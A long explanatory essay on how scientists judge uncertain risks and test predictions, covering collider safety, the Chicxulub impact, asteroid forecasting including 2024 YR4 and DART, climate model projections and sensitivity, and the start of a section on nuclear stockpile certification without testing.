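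This is the weakest step in their case. A flaw in the white dwarf calculations would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from decaying. A disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true, and many physicists would put their combined probability far below 0.15 per cent. But those judgements rest on theory, which can fail as Kelvin's did. The formula does not determine P(X|not A), but it is useful because anyone who applies it has to state a value.

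The history of collider safety suggests that safety arguments can fail. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection effect. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson describes how the case that black holes posed no danger kept changing. Physicists' 1999 assurances turned out to be substantially mistaken, CERN's 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation, and the more elaborate argument followed in 2008. The later arguments were stronger, although the changes can look like rationalisation.

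Johnson's other complaint is harder to answer. John Ellis, who worked on the 2008 report, told a magazine in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and called them a "foregone conclusion". Four of the report's five authors, including Mangano, worked at CERN. People who are already sure of the answer are less likely to find a flaw. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

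A common objection to the formula is that it would rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, so if even the tiniest chance of a flawed argument counts, nobody should ever drop one. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out. With a collider, a specific mechanism makes running it look riskier than leaving it off.

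The reply works for pencils, but it is less clear which other cases it covers. Almost any new technology could imaginably lead to disaster, and abandoning it might also mean losing a discovery that would have prevented one. Someone has to judge whether a suggested mechanism is plausible enough that these two possibilities no longer cancel out, and that judgement can also be wrong.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and readers should believe the reported risk of one in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk should be put at one in a million. The combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

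## Asteroid impacts, past and future

Collider physicists looked to old stars because natural processes had already produced conditions close to those in their experiment. The evidence on asteroids is more direct because they have hit the Earth many times. Geologists can examine what past impacts left behind, and astronomers can track the objects that might strike next.

### A centimetre of clay

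About 66 million years ago, roughly three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying limestone near Gubbio in Italy, where about a centimetre of clay separates Cretaceous rocks from later ones. He wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle, and his father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring the iridium in it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank into the core with the iron, but meteorite dust slowly adds more. More iridium in the clay would therefore mean that it had taken longer to form.

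The clay had about 30 times as much iridium as the limestone around it, far more than slow accumulation could explain. The Alvarezes and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found similar increases in Denmark (160 times) and New Zealand (20 times). They found no plutonium-244, which should have been present if a nearby supernova had supplied the iridium. The four proposed an asteroid impact, as Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025) recounts. They argued that its dust had blocked out the sun and stopped plants from growing.

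The team also used the iridium to estimate the asteroid's size. Gubbio had about 8 billionths of a gram under each square centimetre, which would come to about 41,000 tonnes over the whole Earth. Primitive meteorites contain about half a part per million of iridium, so the dust must have included about 80 billion tonnes of asteroid. Judging from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, the team assumed that only 22 per cent of the material rose high enough to spread around the world. The whole asteroid would then have weighed about 370 billion tonnes and measured about 7 kilometres across. Using this and three other methods, they settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

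Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, told the team that he had published quite a few papers on the cause of the extinction and that at most one of them could be right. The new hypothesis could do better than its rivals only if it predicted evidence that geologists could look for.

Dust spread worldwide by an impact should have settled on land as well as at sea. In 1981 geologists found the iridium in rocks from a freshwater swamp in New Mexico, which ruled out a quirk of ocean chemistry as the explanation. Volcanoes remained a serious alternative, since chemists detected iridium in particles from Kilauea in Hawaii in 1983, and huge eruptions had been under way in India around the time of the extinction. But in 1984 geologists reported quartz grains from the boundary clay in Montana crossed by sets of microscopic parallel planes. Similar quartz had been found at impact craters and nuclear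 test sites, and no known eruption produces it.

The hypothesis also implied a crater, probably close to 200 kilometres wide. Failing to find one would not have refuted the hypothesis, because the asteroid had most likely fallen in the sea, and some of the sea floor of that age has since slid beneath the continents. Two geophysicists working for Mexico's state oil company, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, had already noticed a large circular pattern in the magnetism and gravity of the rocks under the Yucatán peninsula. They described it at a conference in 1981, but few people looking for the crater heard about it.

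Around 1990 Alan Hildebrand, then a graduate student, was studying boundary deposits in Haiti. Impact debris is thicker and coarser near its source, and these deposits suggested that the source was close by. Hildebrand and Penfield tracked down rock samples from old oil wells in Yucatán and found shocked quartz in them. The structure is about 180 kilometres wide and centred near the village of Chicxulub. Other researchers then dated its melted rock to the time of the extinction.

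In 2010 a panel of 41 scientists reviewed two decades of research and concluded that the Chicxulub impact caused the extinction. The evidence for the impact is stronger than the evidence that it was the sole cause, and some geologists still think volcanic eruptions in India contributed.

### Evidence from traces

In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the philosopher Carol Cleland disputed the idea that research on the past is inferior because nobody can test it in a laboratory. Cleland holds that historical scientists use a different method. In a 2012 summary for the teaching site SERC, Cleland describes how they propose several rival histories and then search for a "smoking gun", a trace that makes one of them a better explanation of all the evidence than the others. Shocked quartz was such a trace for the impact. In Bayesian terms it had a high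 likelihood ratio, because an impact would probably produce it and an eruption almost certainly would not.

Cleland expects such traces to exist because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually has many effects, and a few of them are enough to show that it happened. A shipwreck leaves timber on several beaches, cargo on the seabed and a claim in an insurer's books, and an investigator needs only some of these. Someone predicting the wreck would have needed to know about the weather, the charts and the state of the hull, and a gap in any of these could have made the prediction wrong.

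In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), the philosopher Derek Turner replied that this does not show that historical science is as well placed as experimental science. Even when an event leaves many traces, scientists may be unable to choose between rival accounts of it. Erosion, decay and the movement of the Earth's crust destroy traces, and geologists cannot create more evidence, as experimenters often can. The Chicxulub crater survived under later sediment, but the asteroid could easily have hit sea floor that no longer exists.

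Adrian Currie took a more hopeful view in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), arguing that historical scientists can use models, experiments and similar events elsewhere as well as traces of the event itself, and that new techniques can draw information from traces that once seemed useless. Turner had used the colour of dinosaurs as an example of something scientists would probably never know, but by 2010 palaeontologists were working out colours from pigment structures in fossil feathers. The impact hypothesis also drew on evidence from elsewhere, since geologists could recognise shocked quartz only because they had seen it at younger craters and bomb sites. But Currie's argument doesn't guarantee an answer to any particular question, because nobody can tell in advance which lost information a new technique will recover.

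Turner and Cleland also disagree about prediction. Cleland says in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that scientists usually judge hypotheses about particular past events by how well they explain puzzling traces, whereas experimenters judge theirs by whether predictions succeed. Turner (2013) objects in *Historical geology* that this view of prediction is too narrow. The Alvarez case supports Turner, because much of the best evidence for the impact came from places where the hypothesis had led people to look.

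### How often asteroids hit

Geologists estimate how often impacts happen by counting craters. Erosion removes craters on the Earth, but craters on the Moon last for billions of years. Apollo astronauts brought back rocks from some of the Moon's lava plains, and laboratories measured the rocks' ages. Dividing the number of craters on a plain by its age and area gives an average rate. To apply this rate to the Earth, researchers must allow for its stronger gravity and work out how large an asteroid made each crater.

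Astronomers get a second estimate by counting the asteroids themselves. They cannot see them all, but they can estimate how many are missing from how often their telescopes detect objects already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids that a survey detects are already known, the catalogue is about 95 per cent complete, though in practice astronomers also correct for asteroids whose orbits make them hard to see. There are a little under 1,000 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and each has on average about a 1.5-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. For 1,000 asteroids, this means about one impact every 670,000 years. Objects as large as the one that made the Chicxulub crater hit about once in 100 million years.

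Surveys have found more than 95 per cent of kilometre-sized asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The average impact rate implies a chance of about 1 in 6,700 per century, but because only the undiscovered 5 per cent could still hit us in that time, the chance for the next century is about 1 in 130,000. This calculation assumes that the undiscovered asteroids are typical, and it leaves out comets from the outer solar system, which we may detect only months before impact.

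The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of those at least 140 metres wide. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, Farnocchia (2025) estimates that objects about 60 metres wide hit Earth about once every 5,000 years on average. An asteroid of that size could devastate a city but would not threaten humanity as a whole.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

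The asteroid 2024 YR4 became a public test of impact forecasting. A survey telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

Kennedy (2025), in *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*, explains how to estimate the probability of an impact from observations. Every measurement of the asteroid's position has some error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. A computer finds the best fit, then draws thousands of orbits at random from the range that the errors allow. It simulates each one forward to 2032, including the gravity of the Sun, the Moon, the planets and the largest asteroids, and counts how many hit the Earth. In one run 150 of 10,000 did, a probability of 1.5 per cent. Random sampling alone gives this estimate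 a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. Drawing more orbits would reduce that error, but only new observations can narrow the range of possible orbits.

By mid-February 2025 astronomers knew the asteroid's velocity to within about 0.3 metres per second. By 2032 even that small error would spread its possible positions along a line more than 340,000 kilometres long, compared with the Earth's diameter of 12,756 kilometres.

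A simplified example shows why the probability rose before it fell. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to cross anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth covers 12,756 kilometres of it. The chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. If the line shrinks again to 100,000 kilometres, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the Earth will still be on it and the probability will rise to 12.8 per cent. Otherwise it will fall to zero. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, is still 3.2 per cent, so the earlier rise gives no reason to expect another.

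The real figures followed this pattern. The probability of impact passed 1 per cent on 27 January, which moved the asteroid to level 3 on the Torino Scale of impact hazards (0 to 10). According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. It fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent the day after, and 0.004 per cent within a week of the peak.

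Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that a full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and that by then the asteroid had faded so much that only large telescopes could follow it. After their measurements in the second half of the month, the range of its possible positions no longer included the Earth. In 2004, the estimated probability that the larger asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth reached almost 3 per cent. That similar scare ended when astronomers found Apophis in images taken before its discovery.

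The collapse did not mean the earlier figures had been wrong. On 4 February, two weeks before the peak, Farnocchia had presented simulations suggesting that the probability would probably fall below 0.1 per cent but might exceed 20 per cent in the worst case. If such forecasts are well calibrated, 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1 per cent impact probability will miss. Assuming one real impact every 5,000 years, Farnocchia expected an alarm at the 1 per cent level about every 50 years.

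The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) reanalysed the observations, changing how much weight each group of measurements received. The probability reached 5.1 per cent when the analysis kept every measurement, but never exceeded 0.5 per cent when it also discarded outliers, which would have been too low to trigger the international warning. Three monitoring centres published closely matching figures from 27 January onwards, but they used the same observations. Farnocchia's slides record that the centres' results had differed until they met a few days earlier to compare data weights and other choices. They decided that small differences were acceptable but that all three should cross 1 per cent at the same time. Their agreement protected well against software errors, but much less well against a shared mistake about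 data quality.

The Moon remained a possible target, and by mid-2025 its chance of being hit had risen to about 4 per cent. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) give the numbers behind that figure in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. They describe where the asteroid would pass relative to the Earth with a single coordinate. The best estimate was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to pass between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres, and about 4.2 per cent of the bell curve falls within that 2,630-kilometre range.

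In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The new estimate was −280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720, almost 28 standard deviations from the gap. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres, and they found no possible impact on the Earth in the next 100 years. Webb found the asteroid half a standard deviation from where the old orbit had placed it. This tested the old orbit, since a serious error in it would have put the asteroid somewhere else. *2024 YR4* (2026) identifies what may be the same asteroid in survey images from 2016, which would extend the record of its orbit by eight years.

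### Moving an asteroid

A spacecraft might be able to push aside an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. NASA tested this on 26 September 2022 by crashing the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatens the Earth. The pair made a good target because astronomers could detect a tiny change in Dimorphos's speed by timing its orbit.

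Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The impact shortened this by about 33 minutes. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) reports a change in speed of 2.7 millimetres per second, which is consistent with the shorter orbit. Dimorphos moves at about 18 centimetres per second, so it slowed by 1.5 per cent. For a nearly circular orbit, the period changes by three times that percentage, and 4.5 per cent of 715 minutes is 32 minutes.

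NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum shortening of the orbit for success, not as a prediction. If the spacecraft had buried itself in the asteroid, the orbit would have shortened by about nine minutes. The rest of the push came from debris that flew backwards off the surface, like exhaust from a rocket. Simulations before the impact had given widely different estimates of this effect because nobody knew how strong or porous the surface was. The European Space Agency's *First light* describes the deflection as much greater than simulations had predicted.

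The total push was probably about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone supplied, but the figure could be between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the asteroid's mass. Measuring that mass is one of the main tasks of ESA's Hera spacecraft, which reached the pair in late 2026. Its first close images of the damage, released on 25 November, show a crater across almost the whole side that DART hit. The mission scientist Michael Kueppers is surprised that the opposite side shows no major changes, according to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026). Dimorphos is also tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders are drifting around the pair. Before Hera arrived, experts had disagreed about whether they would find a crater, a new shape or no change. The lead scientist says all three predictions were right, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized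 Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026).

Hera is due to move closer in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside Dimorphos. The results should improve predictions for similar asteroids, but a solid or metallic one might respond quite differently. Warning time also matters, because changing a lone asteroid's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second along a nearly circular orbit round the Sun would move it only about 2,500 kilometres in ten years, less than half the Earth's radius. A larger asteroid would need a much stronger push to change its speed by the same amount.

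### From impact to extinction

No other existential risk has a probability supported by evidence this firm. Researchers can't calculate a rate for nuclear wars or engineered pandemics from a long series of past cases. For asteroid impacts they have two largely separate methods, counting craters and surveying asteroids, which would fail for different reasons. Neither method depends on people having survived past impacts on the Earth, so the selection effect that troubled collider physicists matters little here. The physics of orbits is also well understood, and astronomers have checked it against impacts. In October 2008 they found an asteroid about 4 metres wide and predicted that it would hit Sudan within a day. It did, and searchers later collected pieces of it from the desert. Astronomers have since spotted about ten more small asteroids shortly before they hit the Earth.

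The effect of an impact on people is much less certain than its frequency, because researchers cannot work it out by counting craters and tracking orbits. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits Earth about once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. But Chicxulub is the only well-studied case of such an impact causing a mass extinction, and its victims could not store food or grow crops under artificial light, as people might. The death toll from an asteroid one or two kilometres wide would depend on how much dust and soot stayed in the air and how well societies coped with failed harvests.

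## Climate projections that have since come due

Astronomers learn within a few years at most whether a predicted impact will happen. Forecasts of global warming take decades to check, but scientists began publishing them around 1970, and enough time has now passed to check many of the early ones.

A controlled experiment on warming would need a second Earth, identical to ours except for its carbon dioxide, and a century or more to observe both. There is only one Earth, and people have added methane, pollution that reflects sunlight and other influences to it along with carbon dioxide, so scientists cannot tell from temperature measurements alone how much of the warming comes from carbon dioxide. They use climate models to separate these influences and project what will happen next.

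### From energy balance to circulation

The simplest climate model is an energy budget. The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide blocks some of that radiation, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses. Scientists call the initial imbalance a radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. The planet then warms, and a warmer planet radiates more, until the budget balances again. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) write this in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* as:

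N = F + λT

Here N is the rate at which the planet is gaining energy, F is the forcing and T is the warming. The feedback parameter, λ, is the change in N that each degree of warming causes. It is negative in a stable climate, because a warmer planet loses more energy to space. Once the planet stops gaining energy, N is zero and T = −F/λ.

More detailed models calculate λ instead of assuming it. The first ones treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, divided into layers that exchange heat by radiation and by rising air. A general circulation model divides the whole atmosphere and ocean into boxes and applies the conservation of energy, mass and momentum to each box in short time steps. The model calculates winds, currents and rainfall this way. But clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, and different formulas give very different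 amounts of warming.

### Doubling carbon dioxide

The energy budget is enough for a rough estimate of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to Sherwood and colleagues, this doubling immediately cuts the energy leaving the Earth by 2.9 watts per square metre. The upper atmosphere then cools, which adds 0.9 to the reduction, and other quick adjustments add 0.2, for a total of 4.0.

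If nothing changed except temperature, each degree of warming would make the Earth radiate another 3.2 watts per square metre. The planet would therefore warm by 4.0 ÷ 3.2, or 1.25°C.

But warming also changes other things that affect the budget. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. The extra vapour and a related change in how temperature falls with height together cancel 1.15 of the 3.2 watts. Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces and cancel another 0.30, and changes in clouds probably cancel 0.45. That leaves 1.30 watts per degree, so the estimate rises to 4.0 ÷ 1.30, or 3.1°C.

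Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in this sum. The standard deviation on the 1.30 is 0.44, and an error of that size changes the warming more if the true figure is lower than if it is higher. A figure of 1.74 would give 2.3°C of warming, while 0.86 would give 4.7°C. This is partly why scientists have found it harder to rule out a very high sensitivity than a very low one.

### How the old projections fared

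In 1963 the meteorologist Fritz Möller found that calculated warming depended so heavily on a model's assumptions that the carbon dioxide theory seemed questionable. In *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, Mitchell explains how Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald answered this objection. They included both radiation and the heat that rising air carries away from the surface. They also assumed that relative humidity stays the same as air warms, so the amount of water vapour increases. In their model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2°C, without the extreme sensitivity that Möller had found.

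This was an estimate of sensitivity, not a forecast for any particular year. From 1970, Manabe and others combined such estimates with assumptions about future carbon dioxide to project temperatures year by year.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested these forecasts in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added one from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, for a total of 17. They compared each projection with five temperature records. Each comparison started at the projection's publication date, so the modellers could not have known the outcome, and ended in 2017 or when the projection ended. A projection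 counted as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projection and the observations included zero.

Ten of the 17 passed. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can go wrong because the model's physics is wrong, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Climate scientists can't be expected to foresee economic growth or new laws. Their projections are conditional predictions of the kind Popper thought science could make: if the forcing rises by this much, the temperature will rise by that much. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared the warming per unit of forcing in each model with the same ratio in the real world. They multiplied the ratio by 3.7 watts per square metre, their figure for doubled carbon dioxide, to express it in degrees:

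implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model with perfect physics would pass this test even if its modellers had badly misjudged future emissions. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988. Its middle scenario overestimated the later warming by about 54 per cent. But forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than it really did, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Adjusting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

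The correction doesn't always improve a model's result. Several projections from the 1970s matched the temperature record well but did worse on the second test. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which exaggerated the response to forcing, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors partly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. That is a fair reading of the later projections, but less fair of the ones from the 1970s.

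The second test relies on estimates of past forcing, which nobody has measured directly and which are especially uncertain for pollution particles. It also works poorly when forcing stops rising. Hansen's low-emissions scenario failed the test while his other two passed, even though all three came from the same model. Because some projections share a model, the 17 are not independent trials.

Even so, the early forecasts had a real risk of being wrong. In the early 1970s many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a forecaster without the theory would have had little reason to expect rapid warming. Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection against a forecast of no change, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than that forecast. The average score was 0.69. A forecast of no change was reasonable in 1970 but easy to beat by the 1990s, when anyone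 could have extended the recent trend.

### Three ways to estimate climate sensitivity

A good record over 50 years does not settle how much warming a doubling of atmospheric CO2 will bring. In 1979 a US panel put this warming, called climate sensitivity, between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Sherwood and colleagues later narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence.

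Process studies estimate each feedback separately, as in the sum above, from satellite observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds.

The historical record shows that the planet has warmed by about 1.03°C since the nineteenth century, in the data used for this estimate, and is still gaining energy at about 0.6 watts per square metre. The forcing is much less certain, because pollution particles have offset an unknown part of the effect of greenhouse gases. Given these figures, a net forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre implies a sensitivity of about 2°C, while a net forcing of 1.2 implies 6.9°C. The historical record is therefore good evidence against very low sensitivities but poor evidence against high ones.

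Evidence from ancient climates fills much of this gap. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was roughly 5°C colder, with a forcing of about −8.4 watts per square metre from ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas levels and dust. That is about 0.6°C for each watt per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 4.0 watts per square metre, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.4°C before any corrections. For the sensitivity to be 6°C, the ice age would have to have been about 7°C colder than recent millennia, and the ice sheets would have to have had less than half the effect that most studies estimate.

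Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayes' rule. For each possible value of λ, they multiplied together the probabilities of the different kinds of evidence. The result was a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. They then repeated the calculation, leaving out one kind of evidence each time:

| Evidence used | 66 per cent range (°C) | 90 per cent range (°C) |
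|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Without process studies | 2.4 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6 to 4.6 | 2.2 to 6.4 |

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the kinds of evidence are independent. Sherwood and colleagues looked for shared errors and found one that worried them. Parts of the tropical ocean have warmed less than models projected, and the resulting cloud patterns have probably held back global warming. Most scientists expect this to be temporary. If it is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the process studies and the historical estimate are too high. Allowing for this widened the 90 per cent range based on those two kinds of evidence slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, but the test covers only an error that the team had thought of.

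In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025), two members of the team, later examined how much the answer depends on judgement. They took the ice age evidence alone and replaced the team's estimates of cooling and forcing with those from another study, which moved the 90 per cent range from 1.2–3.7°C to 2.6–4.7°C.

They also warned that multiplying two kinds of evidence that disagree can give a misleadingly precise answer, because the product is large only in the small region where the two overlap. The two may not be measuring the same thing. For example, feedbacks in an icy world may differ from those in a warm one. Marvel and Webb compared a model that allows for this difference with one that does not. The evidence was far from decisive either way. It favoured the first model by a factor of 1.33 with the original ice age estimates,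 and slightly favoured the second with the alternative estimates.

### Shared code, tuning and hot models

Agreement among climate models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Modelling centres borrow one another's code, use the same textbooks and leave out the same poorly understood processes. If 30 models had unrelated errors of similar size, the error in their average would typically be about 18 per cent as large as one model's. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5, the figure would rise to 72 per cent, and averaging all 30 would reduce the error only about as much as averaging two independent models.

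Modellers also test their models with hindcasts, running them on past conditions to see whether they reproduce what happened. This is a weaker test than a forecast because modellers already know the answer. They tune the uncertain numbers in their cloud formulas and may discard versions that look wrong. Even a good fit can prove little, because a climate sensitivity of 2°C with a strong forcing reproduces the same past warming as one of 6.9°C with a weak forcing, though the two would lead to very different amounts of future warming.

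Zeke Hausfather reports in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* that the newest generation of models shows, on average, about 25 per cent faster warming since 1970 than was observed. Some of the "hot models" among them have a climate sensitivity above 5°C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped using a simple average of the models as its best projection and weighed them against other evidence. Removing the hot models restores the match with past warming, but this is not a new predictive success, because scientists used past warming to help decide which models were too hot.

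The climate will also move beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested the models. CBS News' *Climate change pushed Earth to its limits in 2026* reports that carbon dioxide is higher than at any time in the last two million years. Ancient warm periods offer some guidance, but scientists have to infer their temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from chemical traces. The usual definition of climate sensitivity also leaves out slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets.

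The philosopher Wendy Parker proposed a more modest standard in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009). Every climate model contains simplifications its makers know to be false, so a good fit with observations can't show that the model is true. Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as projecting the global average temperature to within half a degree. They then need a reason to think the model's successes are relevant to that purpose.

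On Parker's view, the work of Hausfather and colleagues is good evidence that models are adequate for projecting global temperature a few decades ahead, given the forcing. It is much weaker evidence about rainfall in one country, or about the cooling from smoke after a nuclear war. A model that runs too hot might still be useful for studying which regions warm fastest. Parker's standard also avoids the dispute over whether anyone can ever validate a model of the Earth. But the standard is hard to apply to a projection a century ahead, because it is often unclear which past successes are relevant.

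### The jump in temperature since 2023

The years 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest on record. The World Meteorological Organization put 2025 at 1.44°C above pre-industrial levels despite La Niña, a cooling Pacific pattern, according to Hindustan Times' *2025 was third hottest year on record* (2026). Some scientists took this jump as a sign that warming had sped up. Others remembered the early 2000s, when temperatures fell below the model average and sceptics said warming had stopped. That gap mostly disappeared once natural cycles turned and researchers corrected for a switch from ships to buoys in ocean measurements.

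Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf (2026) found a statistically significant acceleration in warming after subtracting the estimated effects of volcanoes, the Sun and El Niño. The unadjusted temperatures show no detectable acceleration. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but points out that the subtraction is imperfect and that the tests ignore the resulting uncertainty.

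Whether models anticipated the jump depends on which models and which years one compares. Hausfather compared three generations with observations up to late 2025:

| Models | Average warming since 1970, compared with observations | Recent warming |
|---|---|---|
| Run around 2004 | About the same | Observations exceed the model range for trends starting after about 2003 |
| Run around 2011 | About 10 per cent faster | Observations exceed the model range over the past 18 years |
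| Run around 2020 | About 23 per cent faster | Observations are close to the model average, or slightly above it |
| Run around 2020, without hot models | Similar | Observations are within the model range |

Lenssen found that warming in the newest models, after similar screening, does speed up on average, from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. Individual runs vary so widely that the change would be hard to detect in any one of them, and the observed climate is equivalent to a single run. Observed warming over the past 15 years has been about 0.4°C per decade, but Hausfather attributes part of this to natural variation and puts the human-caused rate at about 0.27°C.

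The extra warming may reflect errors in the modellers' assumptions about human behaviour or in the models' physics. Ships and Chinese power stations now emit less sulphur, which forms particles that reflect sunlight, and the modellers' scenarios did not fully include these cuts. If the cuts explain the extra warming, the physics may be fine. If clouds are amplifying warming more than expected, the physics needs correcting and future warming will be greater than projected.

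Hansen favours a high estimate of climate sensitivity. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (2026), Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues argue that cooling from pollution was still growing between 1970 and 2005 and hid part of the response to greenhouse gases. On this basis, they forecast in June that 2026 would be the hottest year yet. Hindustan Times calculated in *Will 2026 rank as the warmest year on record?* (2026) that, as of mid-July, the rest of the year would have to average 1.77°C above pre-industrial levels to set the record. The same part of 2023 averaged 1.68°C.

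A strong El Niño then developed. Enikos' *Copernicus* (2026) reports that the world was more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels for seven days in a row, from 18 to 24 November, which had never happened before. But a record year would be only weak evidence for high climate sensitivity, since ordinary warming plus a strong El Niño could also produce one.

A better test is the date when long-term warming passes 1.5°C. The averages of the models run around 2004 and around 2011 both reach that level in about 2030. The full set of newer models, including the hot ones, reaches it around 2025. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. The newer set's date was therefore too early, and the older models' date may turn out to be nearly right.

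## Certifying nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. Since then, the people who certify its weapons have been unable to check their judgments against a nuclear test, whereas climate modellers can check an old projection once enough years have passed. Congress passed a moratorium on testing in 1992, and every president since has kept to it. The United States also signed the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force.

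Meanwhile the weapons have aged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the law requires the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of US nuclear forces to assess every year whether the weapons are still safe and would still work. Their assessments go to the president and Congress. The directors also consider whether there is any technical reason for a nuclear test.

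Engineers can test many parts of a weapon separately, but not the part that produces the nuclear explosion. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the processes inside that part are too fast, hot and interdependent for any experiment short of a nuclear explosion to reproduce all of them.

### What replaced the explosion

The US programme for maintaining weapons without testing them, which began in 1993, goes by the name of stockpile stewardship. It relies on four kinds of evidence:

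- Archived tests. By its own count, the United States held 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. They gave the yield and a few other broad results, but seldom showed why a device had behaved as it did.
- Non-nuclear experiments. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives on an amount of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. They had done 34 of these by May 2024. They also measure how the materials in a weapon change with age.
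- Simulation. Computers about ten million times as powerful as those of the early 1990s calculate how a weapon would perform.
- Expert judgement. Weapon designers decide which problems matter and whether the evidence on each is good enough.

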